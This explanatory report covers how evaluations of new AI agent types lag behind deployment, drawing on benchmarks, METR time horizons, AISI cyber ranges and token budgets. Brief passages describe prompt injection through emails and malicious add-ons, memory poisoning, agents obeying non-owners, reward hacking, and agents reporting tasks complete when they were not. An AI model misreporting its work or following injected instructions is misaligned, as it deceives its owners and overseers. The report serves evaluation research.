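# Evaluating New Types of AI Agents When Test Methods Lag Behind

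## What is a new type of AI agent, and what does an evaluation assume about it?

An AI agent is a system that runs on an AI model and pursues a goal over several steps by using tools. A coding agent reads a program's files, edits them and runs tests until a bug is gone. A browser agent clicks through web pages to book a table, and a personal agent works through its owner's email. Developers, regulators and buyers rely on evaluations, or structured tests, to find out what agents can do and how they fail. A new kind of agent can reach users before anyone has a validated way to test it, and this delay is the evaluation lag. How much the lag matters depends on whether the old tests still work on the new agent, which in turn depends on what the test designers assumed.

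The word "agent" has no settled meaning. In *Defining AI Agents*, Lassiter and Bent (2026) compare OpenAI's definition, "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", with one from Anthropic, which emphasizes that a language model directs its own process and tool use. Researchers apply the label to programs that call a tool, programs that pursue a long objective alone, and programs that adapt over time, and each kind needs different tests.

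### The model and what surrounds it

A model on its own only turns input into output. The scaffold is the software around it that supplies tools and memory and runs a loop in which the model chooses an action, receives the result and chooses again. Permissions determine what the tools are allowed to access. The surroundings are what the tools act on, such as a copy of a code repository, a live website or somebody's inbox.

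Suppose a user pastes a fraudulent email into a chat window and asks for a summary. The email says that a supplier has changed its bank details. If the model treats it as genuine, the user gets a misleading summary, but no money moves unless a person sends it. If the same model is connected to the company's mailbox and payment system, and runs on every incoming message without an approval step, the same mistake sends money to the fraudster, even though the model itself hasn't changed.

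Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, argue that the profile of an agent built on a given model may vary hugely with its environment and tools. They contrast an AI financial adviser that can only recommend trades with one that executes them. A safety test of the bare model therefore misses much of the risk. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers, treats the model and its scaffold as one object of measurement. The guide calls the scaffold an "agent harness", but here "harness" means only the testing software, which sets up tasks, runs the agent on them and records the results.

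### What each part of an evaluation takes for granted

One example is SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding test. In each task, the agent gets a bug report from a popular Python project and changes the code. The solution passes only if the failing tests now succeed and nothing else breaks.

The designers of such tasks assume that somebody gives the agent a complete job with a recognisable end. Anthropic's rule of thumb is that two experts in the field should independently reach the same pass or fail verdict. This is difficult even for code. An audit of Terminal-Bench, another coding test, showed that a task could ask for a script without saying where to save it. The grader checked only one location, so an agent could fail through no fault of its own.

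The harness normally starts every attempt, or trial, from a clean environment because leftovers from earlier trials can distort the result. Anthropic saw Claude gain an unfair advantage on some internal tests by examining the project history from earlier trials. A clean start suits an agent that begins each job afresh in real use, but it assumes that the agent's past does not matter. The harness must also resemble the product in other ways. El Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, count the tool interfaces and the starting state of the environment among an agent's inputs, so a failure may reflect a broken harness instead of a missing ability.

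The scorer, or grader, may then inspect the transcript (the full record of what the agent did) or the outcome (the state of the world afterwards). A travel-booking agent's transcript can end with "Your flight has been booked" when the database holds no reservation. Anthropic usually prefers to grade what the agent produced, because agents regularly find valid approaches that designers did not foresee. This works if everything important is visible in what the scorer inspects at the time of the inspection.

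Scores also depend on how many times the agent tries each task. If an agent succeeds on a task with probability *p*, and trials are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* trials is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, and the chance that all *k* succeed is *p*^*k*. With *p* = 0.75 and three trials, these are about 98% and 42%. Which number matters depends on the use. A programmer may be happy with one good answer out of three, but a bank customer will not be. These formulas don't apply to an agent that remembers its earlier attempts, because its trials aren't independent.

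Most evaluations also rely on a human reference, which may be a known working solution, an expert's verdict, or the time a skilled person needs for the same job. The comparison makes sense only if people do that job under similar conditions and broadly agree on what a good result is.

The last part is an inference that appears nowhere in the code. Someone reads that an agent solved 80% of the test issues and concludes that it will fix most similar bugs at work. That conclusion requires the test's tasks, tools, permissions and users to resemble the real ones. It also requires failures to be about equally serious, since an average counts them all the same.

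### Four properties and five levels

To compare agents, researchers need to describe them by more than the name of the model. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 30 deployed agents and includes only systems that have four properties. The properties come from earlier work, including that of Kasirzadeh and Gabriel.

Autonomy means operating with little oversight and making consequential decisions without continuous input. Goal complexity means breaking a high-level objective into subgoals. In practice, the Index required at least three reliable tool calls in a row without step-by-step instructions. Interaction with the environment meant having write access to a computer and a free choice among tools. Generality meant coping with vague instructions and adapting to new tasks.

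Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade each property from 0 to 5. They call interaction with the environment "efficacy" and grade it by how much the agent can change and where it acts. An agent with tightly limited powers in the physical world gets a 3, the same as one with intermediate powers that works only through human intermediaries. A Waymo driverless car scores 2 for generality and 4 for every other property. The older, chat-only ChatGPT-3.5 scores 3 for generality and 2 for both autonomy and efficacy. These grades are judgements, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe the efficacy scale as a heuristic, but profiles like these show why one safety test could not serve both systems.

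Autonomy has the most developed scale. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define it as the extent to which an agent's design lets it operate without user involvement. They separate autonomy from an agent's capability and its range of tools. For example, a program that runs unattended all day but can only call a calculator is highly autonomous, even though it can do very little. They name their five levels after the user's role and apply each to the same request, for a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

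| Level | User's role | What happens to the request | User's control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and does the research; the agent suggests searches and summarises on demand | Full control of the work |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both edit a plan, divide the tasks and work in parallel | Can take over the agent's part at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the work, and asks for the user's views on direction | Feedback, pauses and requests for changes |
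| 4 | Approver | The agent works alone except for logins, obstacles it cannot resolve and consequential steps | Approval or refusal |
| 5 | Observer | The agent delivers a finished report | An activity log and an emergency off-switch |

An autonomy level applies to a configuration, so a single product can have several levels. Staufer and colleagues place ordinary chat at level 1 and "deep research" at levels 3 to 5 within the same product. They also equate level 2 with Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's "intermediate" autonomy, in which the system does most tasks itself and relies on a person for critical decisions. That description fits level 3 at least as well, so converting one scale into the other would be unwise.

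Feng and colleagues propose to measure an agent's level by running it on test tasks without help, then adding user involvement round by round until it reaches a set pass rate. The result depends on both design and ability, so an agent that its developers built to run alone, but that is too weak to finish alone, would get a lower level. Their companion proposal, that an outside body certify the highest level at which an agent may operate, is sounder. A new tool or environment could invalidate the certificate, because either can change how the agent behaves.

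### Stronger, or different in kind

In testing, an agent type is a group of agents similar enough in autonomy, tools, memory, interface and environment that one test method works for all of them. Other groupings serve other purposes. The Index groups its agents by interface, into chat applications, browser agents and business workflow agents, while Anthropic's guide groups agents by job.

Many new agents are stronger versions of a type that testers already know. Anthropic reports that models went from 40% to more than 80% on SWE-bench Verified in about a year. The later agents did the same kind of work as the earlier ones, but better. The test still measured that work even as it ran short of hard problems, and adding harder problems of the same kind would fix that.

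An agent differs in kind when it breaks an assumption the test depends on. Memory is the clearest case. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) uses "always-on" for any agent whose behaviour depends on what it has retained from earlier work, whether or not it runs all day. The paper calls this change "a qualitative shift, not a quantitative one" and argues that it affects what a safety case has to cover. When an agent resets after each job, a designer can reason about one episode at a time and consider the agent well behaved if the prompt is clean and the tool calls are authorised. That reasoning fails once stored records can shape or authorise later actions, because an attacker can plant a false record in an ordinary session that takes effect long after the session ends. A test that wipes the memory between tasks will not reveal this, however difficult the tasks are.

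An agent's behavior also depends on whether it interacts with other agents. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), twenty AI researchers spent two weeks interacting with live agents that had memory, email accounts and the ability to run commands. One failure they documented was that unsafe practices spread from one agent to another, which a test of a single agent cannot reveal. The study reports eleven cases from an exploratory exercise, so it shows that such failures happen, but not how often.

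The four properties are a poor guide to this distinction. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scheme covers memory mainly through goal complexity and has no separate scale for working with other agents. Lassiter and Bent's five dimensions include two that come closer to capturing it, learning and "temporal coherence" (consistency across memory, context and intent). Two agents could score alike on the Index's list and still need different tests.

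All this may matter less than it seems. Anthropic's guide says that similar techniques work across the common types of agent and that teams don't need to invent an evaluation from scratch. *No Reset* (Froger, Bettini and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence. It kept the tasks and graders from two existing benchmarks, one for coding and one for personal assistants, and removed only the reset, so agents worked through up to 40 tasks in a single session. Of the three models tested, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 stayed on average within 1.7 percentage points of its usual score and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 within 0.3. DeepSeek v4 Pro, which had scored about as well as the others on the coding tasks, lost 5.9 points.

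So the old average was a fair guide to the new setting for two models and a misleading one for the third, and nobody could have told which from the original test. The averages also did not show a loss of reliability. On the coding tasks, GPT-5.4's mean score fell by only 0.2 points, but the share of tasks on which all three of its runs succeeded fell by 7.6 points. One long session is still a mild form of persistence compared with weeks of accumulated memory. Anthropic's advice still partly holds, since Froger and colleagues reused old tasks and graders, but they had to change the harness.

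### A coding test applied to an agent with an inbox

OpenClaw is a personal agent that, according to *Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026), runs on its owner's machine with full system access, connects to email and financial platforms, and updates its own memory files. OpenAI launched a similar commercial agent, called dots, on 29 September 2026. According to the launch text quoted in *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for* (Reynar, 2026), a dot reads connected apps in the background and "looks for ways to help". One early tester's dot noticed that he had forgotten to send an invoice, prepared it, and sent it once he approved. If an agent like these scored 80% on SWE-bench Verified, most of the assumptions behind that score would fail.

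- **A complete task.** Nobody wrote a report about the missing invoice; the agent found the job itself. Every SWE-bench task contains a bug to fix, so the test cannot show whether an agent leaves alone what needs no action. *π-Bench* (2026), a test for personal assistants, opens each session with an underspecified request, links 20 sessions into one episode, and scores proactivity separately from completion.

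- **A clean start.** In one of Froger and colleagues' sessions an agent wrote a script that fetched contacts and stopped at 130. The script stayed on disk, and the agent used it again in later tasks, hidden limit included. Runs with fixed-limit scripts of this sort succeeded 77.2% of the time, against 86.7% for runs whose scripts checked that they had every record. The comparison is observational, so other differences between the runs may explain part of the gap.

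- **Trusted input.** Anyone can write to an inbox, and a message may carry instructions meant for the agent, an attack known as prompt injection. *Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026), a security study of OpenClaw, points out that SWE-bench and similar benchmarks do not directly test whether a deployed agent enforces security boundaries, leaks context or seeks approval at the right moment. The agents in *Agents of Chaos* did carry out requests from people who were not their owners.

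- **A scorer that checks the end state.** An agent can send the right invoice and expose a password on the way. *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (2026) therefore calls for safety checks along the whole chain of actions, including skipped confirmations and irreversible damage. The end state still needs checking as well, because in several of the *Agents of Chaos* cases agents reported a task as complete when the system showed otherwise.

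- **A human reference.** A bug can have a known fix. The right reply to a landlord depends on what the owner wants, and two outside experts could reasonably disagree about it. A tester would need far more of the owner's context than a coding task contains, and *Claw-Anything* (2026) criticises existing assistant benchmarks for supplying only part of it. With broader access to a simulated user's digital world, GPT-5.5, since superseded, succeeded on 34.5% of tasks at the first attempt, well below its results on earlier tests. Some of that drop may be plain difficulty.

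- **The inference to real use.** A coding team can discard a bad patch before release. An owner cannot recall a sent email, and one leaked credential may outweigh a thousand well-handled messages, so a success rate per task is the wrong summary of the risk.

The 80% score is still somewhat useful because personal agents write a lot of code to sort through mail and contacts, and the score is decent evidence that this code will run.

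## How far do evaluations fall behind new agents?

Replacing that coding score with one suited to an inbox agent takes several steps. First, someone has to notice that the agent is a new type. Testers then design tasks for it, have skilled people work through them to provide a human time for comparison, and check that the scorer passes good work and fails bad work. After that, they can run the test and publish the result. The evaluation lag technically ends once testers have validated the method, but a buyer or regulator has nothing to use until the result is published.

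### How long the stages take

The stage with the clearest time estimate is running the test. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI agents, publishes time horizons, which measure an agent's ability by how long a skilled human would take on tasks the agent should complete half the time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, staff first connect the new model to a scaffold and adjust the setup on a small set of practice tasks. They then run the model six times on every task in a larger set, roughly 1,000 runs in all. In theory this takes about a day, but the infrastructure breaks or a task needs fixing, and reviewers then check any runs that look like reward hacking (getting the score without doing the intended work). The whole process typically takes "at least 1-2 weeks".

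That time applies to a familiar type of agent, when the test tasks are already written. METR also can't evaluate every model. In May 2026, its list of recent models without a time horizon included Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

Designing the tasks can take far longer. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, spent five months designing, building and securing a single simulated company network for hacking tests, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). A set of browser tasks would probably take less time.

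Testers often skip most of the next stage, timing humans. METR pays professionals to attempt its tasks and averages the times of those who succeed, which gets expensive as tasks get longer. When it revised its task set in January 2026, the number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. Only five of those have a measured human time, down from six before the revision, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). The rest rely on estimates. Timing three people on each of the 31 tasks would take at least 744 hours of expert work, even if nobody failed.

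Nobody has published start and end dates for validating a scorer, but METR's repairs to its tasks give some idea of how long it takes. METR published its first results with its original 170 tasks in March 2025 and was still finding and fixing flaws in them ten months later. When it revised the set, it removed 15 tasks and changed the definitions of 40 others, usually because the description was confusing, agents could easily reward-hack the task, or the scoring contained an error. These flaws seem to have mattered less than one might expect from how many there were, because the new estimates mostly fell within the old confidence intervals.

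Publishing the results adds a few weeks to the delay. AISI finished testing OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on its network on 13 November 2026 and reported the result on 1 December, 18 days later.

Five months of design, two weeks of running and 18 days of writing up add up to about six months, not counting the work of noticing the new type of agent, timing people or checking the scorer. The total combines figures from two organisations and two very different tests, so it is only a rough guide to how long an elaborate evaluation takes. Most of that time goes into design, so even if METR could run its tests overnight, somebody would still need months to write the tasks for a new type of agent.

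### What developers had published by the end of 2025

The AI Agent Index, with its 30 deployed agents, is the broadest survey of what developers have disclosed. Staufer and colleagues began by asking AI research tools for candidates, which produced 95 names. To get in, a system needed all four of the properties described earlier. It also had to meet at least one test of importance:

- at least 10,000 searches, or 20,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub for open-source projects;
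- a developer worth at least $1 billion;
- a developer that belonged to a recognised group of leading AI companies or had signed certain safety commitments.

Finally, the agent had to be publicly available, usable without engineering skills and general-purpose. The last condition excluded GitHub Copilot, which only helps with code, but not Claude Code, which can do other work by writing code. Two experts on the Chinese market checked for omissions. The final list had 12 chat applications, five browser agents and 13 business workflow agents.

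Seven authors then filled in 45 fields for each agent, or 1,350 in all. Each handled certain categories of question for all the agents, which helps consistency, and a second person reviewed every entry. They settled 37 disagreements by discussion. They used only public information and ran no tests. Developers had four weeks to send corrections; 23% answered, and four gave substantive comments.

Developers published no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents. Only four agents had a system card (a formal safety and evaluation document) of their own: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. (One case study in the paper gives the number as two, but the findings and the discussion both give four.) Staufer and colleagues found no information on third-party testing for 23 agents and documented tests for three, Claude, ChatGPT and Codex. They do not explain the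 status of the other four. Developers published capability benchmark scores more often than internal safety results, doing so for nine agents.

Eight of the 45 fields concerned safety, and 135 of the resulting 240 entries for the 30 agents had no public information. Staufer and colleagues kept this figure in the version for a June 2026 conference. Public information was missing from 66% of the safety entries for business agents, 60% for browser agents and 44% for chat agents. Developers did not disclose more about agents with more autonomy. According to the AI Agent Index website, of the 13 agents with frontier levels of autonomy, only the four with system cards had any publicly disclosed safety evaluation of the agent itself.

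Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, works at the top two levels of autonomy, yet Staufer and colleagues found no safety evaluation specific to it, no third-party test and no benchmark score. Outside researchers found several prompt-injection flaws in it during 2025. In the latest count, eight of the 30 agents had known incidents or reported security concerns, up from five in February 2026, when the University of Cambridge announced the results in *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*.

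These findings measure what developers disclose about testing, and a developer may have run tests that it kept private. Staufer and colleagues write "none found" where they found no public information and "none" only where they could confirm an absence. HubSpot, for example, reports that an outside firm tried to break into its agent platform, but gives neither the method nor the results. The Index also doesn't date the first sound test of each agent, so nobody can use it to calculate a lag in months. It supports the narrower claim that, at the end of 2025, a buyer of most of these agents could not have checked their safety from published evidence.

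The survey itself quickly became dated. The first edition, for 2024, covered more systems in less depth, including a number from academic groups. After one year, Staufer and colleagues rewrote the admission criteria to focus on highly agentic products with large real-world effects, and they separated chat, browser and business agents because popular products had emerged in those three forms. They kept only nine fields unchanged, added 16, created another 16 by splitting, merging or editing older ones, and dropped eight (the surviving counts add up to 41, four short of the 45 in use). These changes were partly a choice of depth over breadth, but 24 of the 30 agents had been released or received major agentic features in 2024 or 2025, so a questionnaire designed for earlier agents would have fitted them badly. Because of the changes, comparing the two editions does not give a reliable trend.

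### OpenClaw and Moltbook

The next type arrived just after the Index closed. OpenClaw and Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, drew wide attention in early 2026. Staufer and colleagues could give them only one sentence, which credits them with taking attention and concern about agents "to new heights". The articles cited there, together with dates from the Index and from later tests, give this sequence:

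- 31 December 2025: the Index's cutoff for new agents.
- 2 February 2026: CNBC profiles OpenClaw, which has already been called Clawdbot and Moltbot, as an agent "generating buzz and fear globally".
- 6 February: the security company Trend Micro publishes an article on the "invisible risks" of OpenClaw.
- 8 February: the news site The Decoder reports that malicious skills, which are add-ons for the agent, have turned OpenClaw into a means of delivering malware.
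- 10 February: Northeastern University's news site runs a piece on why the agent is a "privacy nightmare".
- 20 February: the University of Cambridge announces the Index's findings, which do not cover OpenClaw.
- Spring 2026 or later: the *Claw-Anything* benchmark for personal assistants includes results for GPT-5.5.
- 29 September: OpenAI launches dots, its commercial always-on agent.

The malware report was published 39 days after the Index's cutoff and 12 days before the Index's findings became public. The first harm may have occurred before the report. The software had already gone through two names by the time CNBC described it, so its release was also earlier, and any lag counted from February is too short.

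The date for the first dedicated benchmarks is an inference. In May, METR still listed GPT-5.5 as a recent model it hadn't measured, so *Claw-Anything*'s results for that model almost certainly date from the spring or later, at least about two months after the malware report. *π-Bench* also appeared in 2026. *Agents of Chaos* doesn't count as a benchmark because it is an exploratory exercise, which nobody can rerun on the next agent to compare scores.

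Slowness to notice the new type of agent doesn't seem to have been the main cause of delay here. Journalists and security companies were writing about OpenClaw's dangers within the same week. Testers had almost eight months between the first of these warnings and the launch of dots. An agent that spreads inside companies, without a public following, might go unnoticed for much longer, and the Index would not have listed it either, because it includes only publicly available products. The lag also continues after a benchmark appears, because someone still has to show that its scores predict how these agents behave with real owners.

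### AISI's simulated networks

Personal agents are a new type of agent, but AISI's hacking tests show how quickly agents can become too capable for a test even when their job stays the same. The institute builds cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks where an agent tries to get from a limited starting point to control of the whole network. It is easy to date when agents first succeed on a fixed range, and this measure does not depend on METR's human timings.

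AISI began with The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small company network that it estimates would take a person 20 hours. Its earlier exercises had each tested a single skill. No model could complete the expert-level exercises before April 2025, but a year later Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on them 73% of the time.

In April 2026 Mythos Preview also became the first model to complete The Last Ones, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that a newer version succeeded in six of ten by mid-May. The newer version also completed AISI's only other range at the time, Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts, according to Shah (2026) in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. Models had therefore completed both of AISI's ranges within about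 a month of the first success.

It then built a series of harder ones. The hardest, Zero Energy, is the network that took five months. AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, followed many of the defensive practices it would recommend to a real company, and did not plant a weak path for a model to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models solved it in every completed run. Constantin reports 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The median solve took 42.6 hours and cost $429 for GPT-6 Astra, and took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

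AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." An AFP story on Geo News, *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), also describes the institute as surprised.

The new range, Zero Energy, was still worth building because it separated one generation of models from the next. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. But the two newest models could not be separated by success rate, which left only time and cost to compare them on. AISI also ran the models with their cyber safeguards off, and a misconfiguration gave them more starting access than AISI intended, so the results do not show what the public could do with the released product.

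The ranges measure pace only coarsely, because a small, weakly defended network and a hardened one differ in more than difficulty, and the seven or so months between the April and December reports can't be turned into a growth rate. They do show how long a test took to build compared with how long it stayed useful. AISI spent five months building a test, and two models reached the top score the first time it tried them. These were hacking agents, which AISI already knew how to test. It had people who understood the work, outside experts to consult and a clear definition of success. The designers of a first test for personal agents have less of all three.

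### How much agents improve during a delay

A delay matters more when agents are improving fast, and a short formula puts the two together. Suppose the best agent's time horizon today is H, and that the best available horizon doubles every D months. After a delay of L months there have been L/D doublings, so the best horizon is H × 2^(L/D). Dividing by H gives the growth during the delay:

growth = 2^(L/D)

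METR's own revisions provide a real value for L. It published one on 29 January 2026 and the next on 20 November, 9.7 months apart. In the second, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. The exponent is then 9.7/3.6, or about 2.7 doublings, and the frontier grows about 6.5 times between revisions. With the slower trend that METR measured from 2019 to 2025, which it rounds to seven months, the growth is about 2.6 times. The same sum for other delays gives:

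| Delay | Growth if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months | Growth if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks (one METR run) | 1.09 times | 1.05 times |
| 5 months (building Zero Energy) | 2.6 times | 1.6 times |
| 9.7 months (between METR's revisions) | 6.5 times | 2.6 times |
| 12 months (an annual survey) | 10 times | 3.3 times |

On this measure, agents barely improve during a two-week test run, but after a year's wait they are several times as capable as those the test was designed for.

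The factor of 6.5 compares the best agent at the start of the delay with the best one at the end. It does not mean that METR underestimated every model in January by that factor. In January, METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, with a confidence interval from 170 to 729. The interval reflects uncertainty about that model alone. The estimate is as accurate in November as it was in January, and it misleads only if someone uses it to describe the newer agent.

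Errors in the data can affect time horizons much more than their doubling time. In the forum post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If every horizon is too long by the same factor, that factor cancels when a later horizon is divided by an earlier one, so the doubling time stays the same. An error that grows with task length would not cancel. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have introduced such an error by having more skilled people attempt the harder tasks, and has asked METR for the data to check.

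The choice of tasks changes D more than that reanalysis did. When METR changed its task set in January, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Over the 295 days between the two revisions, a doubling time of 165 days implies growth of about 3.5 times, and one of 131 days implies about 4.8 times. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty, so some of the apparent speed-up comes from the change of tasks. Anyone who quotes a growth factor should therefore say which doubling time they used, and giving a range is more honest than giving the single figure of 6.5.

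The formula needs even more care with a new type of agent. METR's doubling times come mostly from software tasks with clear instructions and automatic scoring. An agent that can handle a coding job 6.5 times as long is not 6.5 times as likely to leak its owner's passwords, and it may even be less likely to. The formula also assumes smooth growth, but the success rate on the Zero Energy range jumped from zero for GPT-5.6 Sol to 100% for GPT-6 Astra. The older model's results there would have given a tester no successes to extrapolate from.

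## How can an existing test misread an unfamiliar agent?

People will use existing tests on a new type of agent until somebody builds one for it. An existing test can mislead even when its tasks are hard enough to tell strong agents from weak ones, because the score also depends on how long the agent may work, which scaffold it runs in, what the scorer accepts and whether the agent works alone. Finding the prompts, scaffold and budget that bring out what an agent can do is called elicitation. Testers have already done most of this for familiar types of agent, but they start testing a new type with settings that suited some other agent.

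### Token budgets

Testers cap the number of tokens, the words or pieces of words that models read and write, that an agent may use on each task. An agent that reaches the cap fails even if it was one step from the answer, so a low cap makes agents look weaker than they are.

The number of tokens an agent may use can greatly affect its score. AISI's July 2026 study *More compute, more capability* raised this budget in steps and recorded how scores changed. On AISI's hacking tasks, it estimated the 80% time horizon, the length of task that an agent should complete four times out of five. For the best current models, the horizon was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task, the cap in AISI's earlier research, and about 14 hours with 50 million. One recent model's horizon rose from around 40 minutes to around 4 hours. On two software tests, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million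 tokens improved performance by about 25%. On mathematics and academic questions, where the budget stopped at 5 million, the gain was about 22%.

Longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed token cap cuts off the longest tasks first. For 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 of its own hacking tasks, AISI plotted the fewest tokens any agent had needed against the time a skilled person takes. A one-minute task takes an agent thousands of tokens, an hour-long task takes millions, and a week of work takes billions. No model completed The Last Ones, the simulated company network, with a cap below 30 million tokens, so a tester who set the cap at 2.5 million would have recorded no completions.

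Tokens are only part of the explanation, though. AISI's figures imply that the tokens needed grow no faster than the length of the task, so a cap 20 times as high should let agents complete tasks at least 20 times as long. But the horizon grew only sevenfold, which suggests that agents with plenty of tokens still fail long tasks for other reasons.

In AISI's technical paper *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran six models on five tests outside hacking. They compared the usual published budget with a much larger one and found that the gains from the larger budget were uneven.

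| Test | Usual budget, in tokens | Larger budget | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line work) | 0.9 to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 0.5 to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| FrontierMath (expert mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
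| HealthBench (clinical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The software gains look tiny because McFadyen and colleagues measured them from the top of the usual range of budgets. Most of the 25% improvement came at budgets that the more generous published tests already allow, but a tester using a budget at the low end would have missed it. The FrontierMath figure rests on 12 problems, so 11.7 points amounts to between one and two problems. With an unfamiliar agent, nobody knows in advance whether extra tokens will affect its results as they do in mathematics or as they do on clinical questions.

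Cost is one reason for low caps. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), which compared agents on nine benchmarks, left Claude Opus 4.1 out of a web-browsing test because running it would have cost an estimated $20,000.

### How a cap can reverse a ranking

A low token cap can change how agents rank, because it lowers scores more for agents that use tokens faster. Suppose two agents attempt the same ten tasks. The first solves five within 2 million tokens each and never solves the rest. The second explores more before it acts, and solves three within 2 million tokens each and five more using between 5 and 40 million. The first agent leads 50% to 30% with a cap of 2.5 million tokens per task, but the second leads 80% to 50% with a cap of 50 million.

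*Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them* (Guedes de Souza and Panisson, 2026) found that model rankings can reverse when the token limit changes. Four models answered the same questions with caps from 64 to 4,096 tokens. On school mathematics, Llama-3.3 70B beat GPT-OSS 20B at 256 tokens, 62.4% to 48.6%. At 1,024 tokens, GPT-OSS 20B scored 92.3% and no other model scored above 80.2%.

On competition mathematics with the highest cap, 4,096 tokens, GPT-OSS 20B had the best overall score, 71%. On the problems that all four models finished, Qwen-3 32B led with 86.7%. Part of the reason is that Qwen writes long reasoning before it answers, so the cap often stopped it first. A buyer who needs answers within that cap should still prefer GPT-OSS, but a tester who wants to know which model is better at mathematics could draw the wrong conclusion from the overall score.

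The experiment used fairly small models answering questions without tools, so it doesn't show how often agents change rank. In AISI's data, newer models mostly gained more from extra tokens than older ones did, so a low token cap usually shrank their lead without reversing it. The low cap also made progress look slower. For models released over the past year, the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, so a doubling time measured at the low cap would be too long.

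How an agent compares with people also depends on the budget. In a July note on metrics of model ability, METR (2026) plots score against spending and draws agents' curves with a sharper bend than people's. An agent that makes most of its progress early can outscore a person on a small budget but fall behind on a large one if the person keeps improving.

A generous set-up can also make agents look stronger than they will be in use. McFadyen and colleagues let agents resubmit answers up to 999 times and, in half the runs, told them whether each answer was right. A task counted as solved if any answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting added 25.2 points with that feedback and 9.3 without it. Such feedback is realistic for a coding agent that can run its own tests, but not for an agent choosing a reply to a landlord. In the runs without feedback, scores fell on most of the tests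 when the researchers counted only the first or last answer.

### Scaffolds and harnesses

When METR switched from Vivaria, a harness it had built in 2023, to Inspect, an open-source one from AISI, it could measure how its own software affected results. The two harnesses also came with different scaffolds and prompts. METR tested five models on both, using the same original tasks. The table gives each model's 50% time horizon in minutes, with the 95% confidence interval in brackets.

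| Model | Vivaria | Inspect | Change | Significant difference in task scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 (4.2–18.1) | 6.0 (2.8–12.4) | −35% | Yes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (29–94) | 59 (27–114) | +5% | No |
| o3 | 94 (49–171) | 78 (39–150) | −17% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 (56–247) | 164 (71–437) | +34% | No |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (104–1,285) | 270 (106–1,258) | −7% | No |

The intervals overlap for every model, but this doesn't rule out an effect from the move, because the intervals include uncertainty about the choice of tasks, and here the tasks were the same. METR therefore used a paired test, which takes the difference between a model's two scores on each task to cancel out the task's difficulty. By this test, GPT-4o and o3 did better under Vivaria, so the move to Inspect made them look weaker. Sonnet 4.5's horizon changed by a larger percentage than o3's, but METR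 did not report a significant difference in its task scores.

Even the significant differences were not very stable. When METR repeated the comparison on its new task set, o3 scored 116 minutes under Vivaria and 119 under Inspect, while GPT-4o scored 6 minutes and 5 minutes. So for models doing familiar software work, this change of harness and scaffold mattered less than the choice of tasks.

The effect can be much larger elsewhere. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* reports that the choice of scaffold drastically changes cost and accuracy, and recommends matching scaffolds carefully to models. Testers of a new type of agent cannot yet know which scaffold suits it. A poor match makes the agent look weak, but a scaffold that testers have tuned at length can give better results than customers will get from the product. Someone assessing what a determined criminal could do needs to test the tuned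 version, while a buyer should care more about the version on sale.

### Passing without doing the task

A scorer checks only what its designers thought to check. Suppose a customer asks an airline's AI agent for a refund that the rules forbid. The agent should refuse and leave the database unchanged. A scorer that checks only the database will pass an agent that refuses, but it will also overrate an agent that crashed before reading the message, because that database is unchanged too. A strict scorer can instead underrate an agent, for instance by marking "1250 pounds" wrong because the answer key has "£1,250".

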